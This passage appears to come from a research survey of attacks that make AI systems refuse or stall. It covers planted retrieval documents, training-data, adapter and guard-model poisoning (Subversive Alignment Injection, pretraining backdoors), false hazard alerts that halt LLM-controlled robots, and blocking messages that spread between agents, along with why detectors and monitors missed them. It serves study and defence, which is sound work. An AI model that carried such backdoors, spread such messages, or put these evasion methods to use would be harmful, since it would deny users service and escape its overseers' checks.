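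In the check on refusals, a second model read the question, the documents and the refusal, and judged whether the documents justified refusing. The check failed because the planted page supplied a reason to refuse. A checker that has only the retrieved documents can't detect that a court order is invented, so it would need another source to check them against.

The invented details seem to matter mainly for getting past the plausibility filter. When Li and colleagues removed details such as dates, files and events, the share of documents that passed the filter fell from 96.3% to 14.8%, and the share of questions blocked fell from 75.0% to 11.1%. But about three-quarters of the documents that passed still caused a refusal, much the same as before, so a vaguer story may be enough to make the model refuse.

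Retrieving more documents weakened Jamming, at least on some models. With Vicuna-7B, its success rate fell from 72% with three documents to 26% with ten. TabooRAG's success rate generally rose as the number of retrieved documents increased from one to ten, because the retriever became more likely to include the planted one. Adding keyword search to the retriever also raised TabooRAG's success rate on all three datasets. Reranking, in which another model reorders the results, had mixed effects. One reranker cut the success rate on MS-MARCO to 54.9%, while another raised it on Natural Questions to 89.8%.

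SecAlign, a promising defence, has not been tested against TabooRAG. It trains a model to separate its instructions from the material it reads and to prefer answers that ignore planted text. In Shafran and colleagues' tests on three models, SecAlign cut Jamming's success rate to between 5% and 20%, even though Jamming's tuned documents, like TabooRAG's, contain no instructions. It might help less against a document that looks like relevant evidence, and it can make a model ignore some legitimate instructions.

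### What the attack requires outside the laboratory

Preparing a TabooRAG document takes about nine model calls and 17,000 tokens. A Jamming document takes about 3,900 calls and 3.5 million tokens, enough tokens to prepare some 200 TabooRAG documents. Preparing a TabooRAG document also leaves no trace on the target service, whereas Jamming requires sending it thousands of odd requests.

The attacker still has to write a separate document for each question. The results with reworded questions suggest that, for at least some kinds of question, one document covers many ways of asking the same thing. But the page about the clock tower's designer would probably not stop the chatbot from giving the tower's opening hours. This makes the attack better suited to hiding a particular fact than to shutting down a whole service. It is most useful where the attacker can predict the questions, as in a compliance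 review that asks the same questions about every company's files.

Getting the document into the results may be harder in practice than in the experiments. The researchers added documents directly to fixed collections and ranked them by their text alone. A web search engine can also consider how many other sites link to a page, how old the site is and whether people trust it, so a new page with a strange story might never reach the top five. On a wiki, an editor might delete it. Support tickets, product reviews and complaint files are easier targets, because the deployer wants outsiders to add to them and may rank them only by similarity to the question. If several services search the same collection, one document can reach all of them.

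## Training data poisoned so that the model refuses

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can change the model itself, replacing f with f′ in the earlier notation, so that it refuses wherever anyone runs it. A blocking document leaves the model unchanged and affects it only when a search returns the document.

Xue and colleagues found that ordinary safety training already causes over-refusal. An attacker can exploit this tendency by adding harmless requests paired with refusals to the training data, so that the model extends the pattern to requests it has never seen.

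### How poisoned data gets in

Developers train a model in stages, and different people supply the data for each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection, mostly from public web pages that anyone can write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining collection.

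The provider then trains the model on examples of good answers and proper refusals, a stage often called alignment. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) describes three ways an attacker can poison this data. The attacker can publish a dataset on a sharing site such as Hugging Face and wait for a provider to use it, take paid work writing examples, or submit misleading feedback as a chatbot user.

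Many deployers also fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose. They may download that dataset from a stranger, or download an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without replacing it. An attacker can poison an adapter on their own computer and upload it.

The number of deployments that inherit the refusals depends on what the attacker poisons.

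| What the attacker poisons | Who inherits the refusals |
|---|---|
| A provider's pretraining or alignment data | Every deployment of that model, unless later training removes them |
| A shared model or adapter | Every deployer that downloads it |
| A shared fine-tuning dataset | Every deployer that trains on it, if the attack works on its model |
| One deployer's private fine-tuning data | That deployer alone |
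| A guard model's training data | Every deployment whose requests it checks |

The experiments that have produced refusals did so by poisoning fine-tuning data, adapters or guard models. Poisoning pretraining data would reach the most deployments, but the evidence about it comes from attacks with aims other than causing refusals.

### Refusing everything, a topic or a trigger

A model that refused even half of all ordinary questions would score so badly on standard benchmarks that a provider would be unlikely to release it. A model that refuses only questions about one small airline could pass the same benchmarks, because few of them mention the airline. If the model refuses only when a trigger is present, a tester would discover the refusals only by including the trigger by chance.

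Zhang and colleagues, who also made the short phrases that guard models reject, tried to train models to refuse either every request or only requests that begin with a trigger sentence. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they controlled the examples but not the training method. For the general attack, they used 10 harmless requests, each followed by a refusal. For the backdoor, they used 20 examples, in which the model refused only the requests that began with the trigger. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the models refused after this training.

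| Model | 10 examples, no trigger | 20 examples, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 12.5 |

The backdoor may have worked better because a trigger gives the model a clear cue for when to refuse, but the backdoor also had twice as many examples. To use the backdoor, the attacker has to get the trigger into users' requests, for instance through a shared prompt template. Zhang and colleagues' trigger was an ordinary, polite sentence, so someone reading the template would have no reason to remove it.

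GPT-4o mostly resisted both attacks, which is somewhat reassuring about larger models. But the attacks used only 10 or 20 examples, and the result doesn't show how GPT-4o would respond to several hundred.

### Subversive Alignment Injection

In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) poisoned models to refuse questions about a chosen group or topic, an attack they call Subversive Alignment Injection (SAI). The topic itself sets off the refusal, so the attack needs no separate trigger.

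In the main experiment, the researchers trained adapters on 10,000 examples. About 8,500 were general instructions with normal answers, 300 were genuine safety examples, and 1,200 were for the attack. GPT-4o wrote the requests to be refused. To limit refusals to the target group, the researchers also included the same requests about other groups, with helpful answers. A model trained to refuse a question about men's careers but answer the same question about women's learns to refuse based on the group.

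They did this with four older open models and four targets: men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. The models refused 88% to 91% of requests about the targets and only 2% to 3% of other requests. Their helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to those of unpoisoned models, so a deployer who checked only those scores would have found little wrong.

The researchers measured bias by the gap in how often the model answers two groups:

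gap = |share of requests answered for the target − share answered for others|

With fewer poisoned examples, the attack weakened. On Llama 2 7B, the average refusal rate for the targets changed as follows.

| Poisoned share of the data (%) | Targeted requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 68 |
| 5 | 76 |
| 12 | 90 |

Al Mamun and colleagues say that poisoning 0.1% of the data is enough to cause bias and censorship, but a 4% refusal rate is barely above the rate for other topics. They got a stronger result when they poisoned 0.2% of the data (about 20 examples in a dataset of 10,000) to block only questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy. Llama 2 7B refused 73% of those questions and Llama 3.1 8B refused 76%. An attacker therefore needs far less data to suppress one subject than to shut out a whole group.

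### What the refusals did in applications

The researchers then built services on poisoned models. One was ChatDoctor, an open medical assistant that asks patients for their ethnicity because it can affect medical advice. They fine-tuned a poisoned Llama model on 10,000 genuine doctor-patient exchanges, as an honest developer would. With 1% of the earlier data poisoned, it refused 23% of medical questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, about 23 percentage points more than for other patients. On nine other chat tasks, including career advice, education and marketing, poisoning the same share of data produced refusal rates of up to 40% and a gap of 38 points.

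In a third application, a model summarised each job applicant's CV and then judged whether the person suited the job. The attack made it refuse to summarise the CVs of Stanford graduates. The refusal listed no qualifications, so the candidate scored badly. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the system rejected 27% of the Stanford CVs, but 2% of the same CVs when they named another university. (The researchers report a gap of 27 points, though these figures imply 25.) The employer would see a low score and might never learn that the model had refused.

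Further training on clean data reduced the refusals but did not remove them. Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned a heavily poisoned Llama 2 model on 1,000 examples about cricket. After 150 passes through the data, the model still refused 19% to 27% of requests about the original targets.

### Why the usual defences missed it

PEFTGuard, a program that inspects an adapter's weights for signs of poisoning, classified all 10 SAI adapters it checked as harmless, even though the researchers had added SAI adapters with other targets to its training data. It correctly flagged adapters poisoned for other purposes, such as jailbreaks.

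They also tried detectors that look for unusual activity inside the model while it answers. These caught about 99% or more of prompts that set off conventional backdoors, but scored only 5% to 13% on SAI. The researchers call these scores accuracy, but with equal numbers of poisoned and clean prompts, guessing would score 50%. The accompanying statistics suggest the scores are more likely the share of poisoned prompts caught. The detector was trained on refusals about men and didn't recognise refusals about the Democratic Party.

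Filtering the training data did no better. One method discards the examples that are hardest for a model to learn, on the theory that poisoned examples conflict with what the model has already learned. Discarding half the data this way removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about what random deletion would achieve. A safety-trained model has already learned to refuse, so refusal examples are easy for it to learn.

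Al Mamun and colleagues express this as the smallest change in a model's behaviour that would produce the refusals. If the model currently refuses a question with probability p and the attacker wants it to refuse with a higher probability α, the change is at least:

α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − p))

A model that already over-refuses on a subject should be easier to push into refusing nearly every question about it, because its behavior has to change less. The KL divergence of a 90% refusal rate from a 1% rate is about 3.8 nats, compared with about 1.8 nats from a 10% rate.

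The amount of change needed to teach the model a new kind of answer has the same form, plus an extra term for changing what the answers say. Refusal therefore takes less change if the model is already at least as likely to refuse as to give the new answers. The researchers also claim that refusal takes less change whenever the extra term is above zero, but that doesn't follow, because a small extra term may not make up the difference if the model almost never refuses the question. Still, when they trained Llama 2 on the same 100 prompts, teaching it to refuse required smaller changes to its weights than teaching it the new answers.

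SAI also worked in federated learning, where several organisations improve a shared model by training on their own data and sending only the changes in its weights to a central server. One malicious participant in ten made the shared model refuse 59% of targeted requests, or 66% if that participant also gave the poisoned examples extra weight in training. With two malicious participants in ten, the model refused at least 91% of requests about the Democratic Party under each of four defences meant to discount or discard suspicious changes.

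### Refusals that appear only after fine-tuning

A deployer might test a downloaded model, find nothing wrong, fine-tune it on clean data, and only then start getting refusals. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, built models that behave this way. Fine-tuning takes the place of a trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know what data the deployer will use.

In each round of training, the attacker copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on general instructions, and measures how far the copy is from refusing harmless questions. The attacker then adjusts the original to reduce a weighted sum:

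loss = a × (difference from a normal model) + b × (error on refusals after simulated fine-tuning) + c × (error on refusals after random changes to the weights)

The term weighted by a keeps the model looking normal before release. The term weighted by b prepares the model to start refusing when it is trained further, and the random changes help this happen even if that training differs from the attacker's simulation.

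The table shows the percentage of harmless questions that the models refused before fine-tuning and after 2,000 steps on three kinds of data.

| Model | Before | General instructions | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, normal | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, attacked | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 25.2 |
| Phi-2, normal | 2.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Phi-2, attacked | 4.6 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |

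General instructions and programming data mostly teach the model to answer requests, which works against refusal. Maths data does this less, which may be why the refusals emerged after maths training. A company that fine-tuned a model for maths would probably test its maths, and might not notice that the model now refused a quarter of ordinary questions.

This attack is less dependable than SAI. Its success seems to depend heavily on how the deployer fine-tunes the model, though Gloaguen and colleagues tested different training settings only on a version that inserts advertising. After maths training, the advertising appeared in 26.1% of answers if the deployer updated the whole model and in 3.6% if the deployer trained an adapter. The attack also needs far more computing power than ordinary poisoning, so the researchers used models with at most 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers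 that make up a model). They advise deployers to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning. Adding small random changes to a downloaded model can also bring out the hidden behaviour before any fine-tuning.

### Poisoned guard models

Providers often retrain their guard models because people keep finding new jailbreaks. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined a fast retraining method that Anthropic's safeguards also use. They applied it to Meta's Llama Guard 4 and poisoned 1% of the training data so that the guard model would reject a chosen kind of harmless request.

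Depending on which format the attack targeted, the poisoned guard model rejected every harmless multiple-choice question or every question in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, while questions in most other formats got through. A product usually formats its requests the same way each time, so this kind of poisoning could block one product entirely without affecting others.

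Poisoning could also target subjects and names, though the results were less consistent. Rejection rates for five targeted academic subjects ranged from 47% for high-school biology to 98% for professional law. Subjects that were not targeted averaged about 5%. Another version rejected 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. Without poisoning, the rates for formats and subjects were close to zero.

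Huang and colleagues point out that the provider is less likely to notice an attack with a narrow target. Routine monitoring would show a rise in false positives across all requests, but a rise limited to requests that name one company could look like a few customers' complaints. They did not attack a provider's own classifiers, whose training data may be better screened.

### The 250-document result

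Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a model during pretraining. They kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their datasets. Earlier studies had usually measured poison as a share of the data, which suggested that large models would be hard to attack because they learn from so much text.

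Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document had a short piece of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random word pieces. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

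These models learned to produce gibberish rather than refusals when given the trigger, and they wrote normally without it. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions or refuse them. This is still a denial of service, but it is obvious because nobody would mistake random text for a safety decision.

In other experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests. The results suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data for these behaviours too. If this also holds for refusals, the 200 or so examples behind SAI's 68% refusal rate might do similar damage in a dataset 100 times larger, where they would be 0.02% of the data, but nobody has tested this for SAI.

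A pretraining backdoor also has to survive the provider's later training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic alignment training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that a gibberish backdoor survived such training, but the attacker in that study controlled 0.1% of the data, hundreds of times the share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. A refusal backdoor might survive better or worse than a gibberish one. Alignment training teaches a model to refuse some requests, which could reinforce the attacker's examples, but it also rewards helpful answers to harmless requests, which would counteract them.

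### Whether newer and larger models resist

Newer open models don't seem to be harder to poison. With 2% of the training data poisoned, SAI made Llama 3.1 8B refuse about 72% of targeted requests, slightly more than Llama 2 did. Kim, Lampos and Drayson planted refusal and other backdoors in the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, both from 2025, and the triggers worked about 99% of the time (*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, 2026). Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues studied backdoors, including some that make a model refuse harmless requests, in models of up to 32 billion parameters (*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, 2026).

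However, the attacker has a lot of control in these experiments. In Kim and colleagues' refusal experiments, one training example in six was poisoned, and the model trained on the poisoned data last. These conditions reasonably represent a stranger's adapter or a deployer's contaminated dataset. They are much weaker evidence about a commercial model, whose provider filters the data, trains the model through several more stages, and measures over-refusal before release. The only direct evidence about a large commercial model of that kind is that GPT-4o, now an old model, resisted a handful of poisoned examples.

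Training a model to give the attacker's refusal only when the trigger is present also takes work. When Kim and colleagues trained models on a standard set of poisoned examples, the models often gave that refusal without the trigger, especially to harmful requests. To confine it to prompts with the trigger, they had to add 2,000 more examples of normal answers and proper refusals. An attacker who can add only a few documents to a provider's data can't control the rest of the data in this way, so the refusal might appear without the trigger often enough for testers to notice.

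### Finding and removing poisoned refusals

Research on detecting backdoors has mostly focused on models that become too permissive. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 poisoned models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, for testing detection methods. The attacks make the models stop refusing, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a negative tone, or disparage a particular person, but none causes refusals.

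Hughes and colleagues assumed that the investigator has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model for comparison. Methods that used the model's gradients to search for the trigger never found it and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead. A simpler method tested about 24,000 candidate triggers on some 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. An investigator would have to guess it, which is feasible for a single word but much harder for a sentence.

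The same search could add each candidate to harmless questions and check for refusals. It would probably raise many false alarms, because words about weapons or hacking can make a normal model refuse. The investigator would need to look for harmless words that cause refusals. A topic attack like SAI may have no single word that does this.

Mahmoud and colleagues instead examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that breaks it into thousands of separate features. They found a few features that several kinds of backdoor shared. A detector trained only on a jailbreak backdoor could recognise triggers for other backdoors, including ones that cause refusal. Its scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector might help an investigator decide which prompts to examine, but it would make too many mistakes to block requests automatically.

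Even after finding a refusal backdoor, a defender may struggle to remove it without damaging the refusals that the model needs. Mahmoud and colleagues could prevent many other backdoors from forming by suppressing the shared features during training, but refusal backdoors proved harder to suppress. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of refusal mathematically. They measured a direction b in the model's activations that distinguishes triggered requests from ordinary ones, and several directions associated with refusing harmful requests. They then changed the weights W in each of the middle and later layers:

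W′ = W − u(b·W)/|u|²

Here u is the part of b that doesn't overlap with the ordinary refusal directions. The edit stops the layer from writing anything along b but leaves its output along the refusal directions unchanged. The more closely the backdoor resembles an ordinary refusal, the smaller u is, and if u were zero, no such edit would exist.

Refusal was the hardest of the three behaviours that Kim and colleagues tried to remove. After the edit, triggers still caused refusals up to 6.5% of the time on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen. Most other methods left the rate near 100%. One cut the rate to 0.5% by retraining the model to answer normally when the trigger was present, but the model then gave more harmful answers. Both that method and the edit require the defender to already know the trigger.

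A developer can also act before any backdoor forms. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes adding defensive examples, containing the defender's own triggers, to about 1% of the training data. In tests that included refusal backdoors, this reduced the attacks' success to near zero across several kinds of trigger. But only the party training the model can use this defense. A deployer that rents a model through a provider's service has neither the training data nor the weights, so it can look for poisoned refusals only by sending harmless requests on the subjects its users ask about.

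## False hazard alerts that halt robots, and blocking messages that spread between agents

An attacker can also stop a robot without poisoning its model. Suppose a model controls a robot arm that sorts parcels in a warehouse, and the arm has a microphone so that people nearby can warn it of danger. An attacker hides a cheap loudspeaker behind a shelf and plays a false warning that the arm's motor is overheating. Speech-recognition software turns the warning into text, the model reads it, and the arm stops, as the deployer would want if the warning were true.

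Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, call this semantic denial of service because it works through the meaning of words rather than by overloading a computer. The attacker needs no access to the model, but Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that anyone close enough to play a sound could also unplug the robot or block its path. The attack would matter more if someone broke into an online speech-recognition service that many robots share, because one false warning could then reach all of them.

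### The robot experiment

Steinberg and Gal tested the attack on a simulated household robot. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of what the microphone had picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, alerting a person or stopping. The attack added one of 15 short phrases to the transcript, none of which had been tuned against a model. Eight were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and seven reported hazards such as smoke or a gas leak.

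The robot ran on one of four vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text: Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The researchers counted hard stops, in which the robot stopped completely. They also counted disruption, which includes hard stops, needless alerts to people, and replies that only acknowledge the warning. Because the robots sometimes did these things anyway, they also calculated:

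net disruption = disruption with the attack − disruption without it

Orders stopped the robot more often than hazard reports did. On average across all models and settings, the most effective order worked 33.9% of the time, while hazard reports worked 1.7% to 10.9% of the time. The most effective hazard report was of an overheating motor, which couldn't be checked by camera. A report of a spill, which could be checked that way, worked only 2.4% of the time.

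Steinberg and Gal say that models from Chinese developers respond most to Chinese, and other models respond most to English. Qwen fits this pattern. Without a defence, one order in Chinese stopped it up to 100% of the time. But InternVL stopped most often for an order in English, averaged over all the defences.

They also tested three deployment modes. In the first, the operator's speech and other sounds shared one transcript. In the second, the transcript labelled each speaker as verified or unknown. In the third, the operator typed commands in a separate channel. The table shows the percentage of hard stops, averaged over all phrases and defences.

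| Model | Shared transcript | Labelled speakers | Separate operator channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1 | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.7 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 12.2 | 14.0 | 3.0 |

The labels marked the attacker as an unknown speaker, but they clearly helped only InternVL. The separate channel helped every model, but the reason is unclear because the paper describes this mode in two ways. In one part, the false alert still arrives in the audio transcript, and in another it is part of the operator's text. If the second description is right, the models were more likely to act on a false alert from the microphone than on one in the operator's text.

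### Why ignoring false alerts means ignoring real ones

The researchers wrote seven system prompts and call them all defences, though one is an ordinary prompt that treats audio as trustworthy. The table shows the effect of a single alert, using the five most effective phrases. Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of hard stops, then the percentage of all disruption.

| Instruction in the system prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
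|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary prompt) | 71 / 77 | 70 / 70 | 45 / 45 | 84 / 96 |
| Obey only registered voices | 39 / 44 | 41 / 75 | 57 / 59 | 94 / 100 |
| Check the alert against the camera | 13 / 31 | 10 / 11 | 71 / 71 | 28 / 86 |
| Slow down and ask the operator | 12 / 53 | 8 / 25 | 32 / 34 | 45 / 100 |
| Reason through four checks first | 12 / 21 | 14 / 14 | 34 / 34 | 28 / 100 |
| Distrust all audio | 5 / 5 | 2 / 27 | 30 / 34 | 10 / 98 |
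| Wait for three alerts in five seconds | 0 / 39 | 0 / 5 | 30 / 32 | 6 / 87 |

Most of the instructions reduced hard stops, but the model has no means of applying them only to false alerts. If a person shouts a warning and a hidden loudspeaker plays the same words, the transcript is the same. Unless something else in the input differs, so is the chance of stopping:

P(stop | alert, real danger) = P(stop | alert, no danger)

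A prompt telling the model to distrust audio cut GPT-5 Nano's hard stops from 70% to 2%. The robot would also stop only about 2% of the time if someone whose hand was caught out of the camera's view shouted one of those phrases. Steinberg and Gal found that under this prompt all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. This is only partly due to the prompt, since spoken hazard reports seldom produced a hard stop under any prompt.

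Checking the camera could separate true alerts from false ones, but only when the danger is visible. It also raised InternVL's hard stops from 45% to 71%. Asking for a registered voice did little, because a model that reads a transcript can't recognise a voice. The speech-recognition software would have to check the voice before the text reached the model.

Instructions that reduced stops also caused other disruptions. When told to distrust audio, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it used its turn to reply that it had heard the alert and would ignore it. Each reply replaced a step in the task, so an attacker could still delay the task by repeating the alerts. Other instructions replaced stops with needless calls for a person, who might learn to ignore such calls.

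Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but don't remove it. The evidence varies by model. Qwen's net disruption under the distrust prompt was 31.5 percentage points, which implies that about two-thirds of its decisions were disrupted without any attack. For Qwen, the defence caused most of the disruption. On Gemini and GPT-5 Nano, the same prompt left almost no net disruption, so its main drawback was the lost response to real danger. The prompt about slowing down also told the robot to alert its operator, so some of the disruption counted against that prompt was the robot following instructions.

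The researchers also ran four-turn conversations in which the model could read its earlier answers. They report three to four times as many hard stops as with single decisions for Qwen and InternVL, and suggest that earlier talk of safety makes a model more likely to stop. But the single-decision rates they used for comparison are far below those for the five strongest phrases. Compared with the rates for those phrases, only InternVL's hard stops clearly increased, from 45% to 78%, while GPT-5 Nano's fell from 70% to 24%.

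Some models seem more likely to refuse after their own past refusals. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), 20 earlier refusals in the context raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on ordinary agent tasks from 0% to 14.8%. One of the Qwen models stayed below 1%.

### Why different alerts work better than repeated ones

An attacker who can play one alert can play several. The table shows the percentage of hard stops for the six most effective phrases.

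| Alerts | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2 | 64.6 | 38.3 | 70.0 |
| Same alert twice | 75.0 | 69.4 | 35.8 | 45.8 |
| Two different alerts | 77.5 | 96.7 | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| Same alert three times | 80.0 | 59.4 | 29.2 | 43.3 |
| Three different alerts | 98.3 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 90.0 |

Repeating an alert sometimes made it less effective, perhaps because the model treated it as a glitch. Using different alerts worked better than repeating the same one on every model. The advantage in this table ranges from almost nothing to 2.7 times, a lower range than the two to eight times that Steinberg and Gal report.

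The models may treat different alerts as independent evidence of the same emergency. An order to stop could be a mistake, but a report of an overheating motor seems to confirm it. This reasoning is expected under safety standards for industrial machines, and it is sound when the signals are independent. In this attack, both alerts come from one loudspeaker, but the transcript the models receive doesn't show that.

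A simpler explanation is that a second phrase gives the attacker another chance to find one that works. If two alerts acted separately, the chance that at least one of them stopped the robot would be:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

On average, a single order worked 19.5% of the time and a single hazard report 5.2%. From these averages, the formula for two separate chances predicts a success rate of about 24% for one of each and 35% for two different orders. The mixed pair actually worked 31.3% of the time, more than predicted, and the two orders worked 28.0% of the time, less than predicted. This fits the idea of confirmation, but the calculation is rough because the averages cover models and prompts that behaved very differently.

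The models' explanations are consistent with this. When two different alerts stopped the robot, 63.0% of the explanations mentioned at least two kinds of signal, compared with 46.1% for repeated alerts. Such explanations don't always reflect what caused a decision, and Steinberg and Gal present confirmation as a hypothesis. If they are right, waiting for several alerts before acting is a poor defence, because the attacker can supply them.

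### Whether safety training causes the halts

The researchers tested a version of Qwen3-VL from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. False alerts caused hard stops 14.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the normal model. Steinberg and Gal infer that the weakness comes from a general tendency to follow instructions, which safety training may strengthen but doesn't create. Refusing a harmful request and stopping at a warning may also be separate behaviours, so removing one would leave the other. The edit didn't protect the model from false alerts, and the altered model disrupted its own work in 65% to 95% of trials with no attack.

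Attackers can also freeze a robot without raising a false safety alert. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes small changes to camera images that make robot-control models output the code for doing nothing. The attack worked 76.2% of the time on average across three open models, and one image could work whatever the user had asked for. But the tests used standard robotics benchmarks, and the attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the changes, whereas a false alert needs only a sentence that a speech recogniser can understand.

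### Signs, and tests on real robots

Written warnings pose the same problem as spoken ones. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared helpful signs, such as a wet-paint notice, with misleading ones. On an image-editing agent, a filter that removed all instructions found in pictures blocked every helpful instruction as well as every misleading one.

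Their alternative uses three model calls. The first lists all the text and symbols in the picture, the second judges whether they are legitimate, and the third plans the task. On six of seven models, the agent then followed at least 90% of the helpful signs and at most 3.3% of the misleading ones. On DeepSeek, it followed only 38% of the helpful signs.

This may not help against false hazard alerts. The misleading signs in the main tests mostly gave the agent a new or unsafe task, while the helpful ones were warnings and prohibitions, so the judging model could tell them apart by type. A false notice about wet paint would look like a helpful sign. Once the judge accepts a sign, the system obeys it instead of the user's instruction, which is what the attacker wants.

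Chang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. Without the three-step design, the arm raised a false safety alert and refused its task because of a phrase in a nearby artwork, yet it ignored a genuine handwritten warning about wet paint. With the design, it handled both correctly. The demonstration covered only one case of each kind, but it shows that stray text can halt a physical machine.

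Other tests with real equipment tried to redirect robots. *CHAI* (2025) used printed signs to sway a robotic vehicle's decisions. It also points out that accepting commands only from known people may suit a household but not a public street, where a robot must heed warnings from strangers.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues photographed a real workspace with printed notes in it, some posing as safety notices, and asked models to plan a sorting task. The notes produced the attacker's chosen outcome in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL. Yet Qwen was one of the models that spoken alerts disrupted most, so resistance to attacks through one channel is weak evidence of resistance through another. Hiding all text in the photographs stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a robot from reading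 labels.

Nobody has demonstrated the full spoken attack, from a loudspeaker playing the alert to a physical robot stopping. Steinberg and Gal inserted the alerts directly into the transcript. *RIPA* (2026) came closer by generating synthetic speech, transcribing it with Whisper and sending the text to a model that controls a robot's movement. The transcript stayed the same across runs, so the results don't reflect how room noise might garble an alert.

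### How a blocking message spreads

A false alert stops only the robots that hear it. When agents work in groups and send each other messages, one stalled agent can also stall the next. In the Contagious Recursive Blocking Attack, described by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, a single message makes an agent repeat the message and pass it on. In simplified form:

a(P) = P

Here P is the message and a(P) is agent a's output after reading it. The output returns to the agent as its next input, so the agent keeps working on P and does nothing else. The output also goes to every connected agent, which does the same. If all of them comply, an agent d links from the entry point stalls after d steps.

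This attack halts the agent without making it refuse anything, and the agent uses computing power the whole time. The message doesn't need a forbidden subject, which makes it hard for safeguards to recognise. When Zhou and colleagues had a model monitor the agents' conversation for dangerous content, it intercepted the attack less than 25% of the time. The message's perplexity was almost the same as that of normal text. They didn't test a simple check for identical messages, which might do better.

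The researchers built groups of agents in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks, and started each attack at a random agent. With three agents sharing a conversation, the attack blocked 63% to 100% of them, depending on the model and framework. With ten, it blocked 30% to 92%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most resistant model in the larger groups. An older attack, which tells agents to repeat an action and ask other agents to do the same, worked slightly better than the new one on that model.

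They also connected the agents in five shapes. The table gives averages over GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Network shape | Agents blocked (%) | Blocked by the older attack (%) | Turns to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (all linked to one central agent) | 95 | 75 | 4.0 |
| Cycle | 91 | 52 | 4.9 |
| Chain | 83 | 44 | 6.0 |
| Tree | 80 | 45 | 5.8 |
| Random | 72 | 42 | 6.1 |

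The attack worked on all five network shapes, but a central agent made it faster and more complete. Many deployers use such an agent to hand out tasks and collect results. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, nevertheless describes the attack as independent of the network's shape.

The frameworks and models were real, but the models are now old and the researchers built the small groups of agents for the test. Later work suggests that messages can spread in more realistic systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that copies itself between agents in a framework already in wide use. It first changes the agent's configuration so that it survives a restart, then carries out whatever the attacker wants, and sends itself to each new agent it meets. The researchers tested it on a closed network with five models. They also surveyed public configurations and found that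 none had enabled the controls that would break this cycle.

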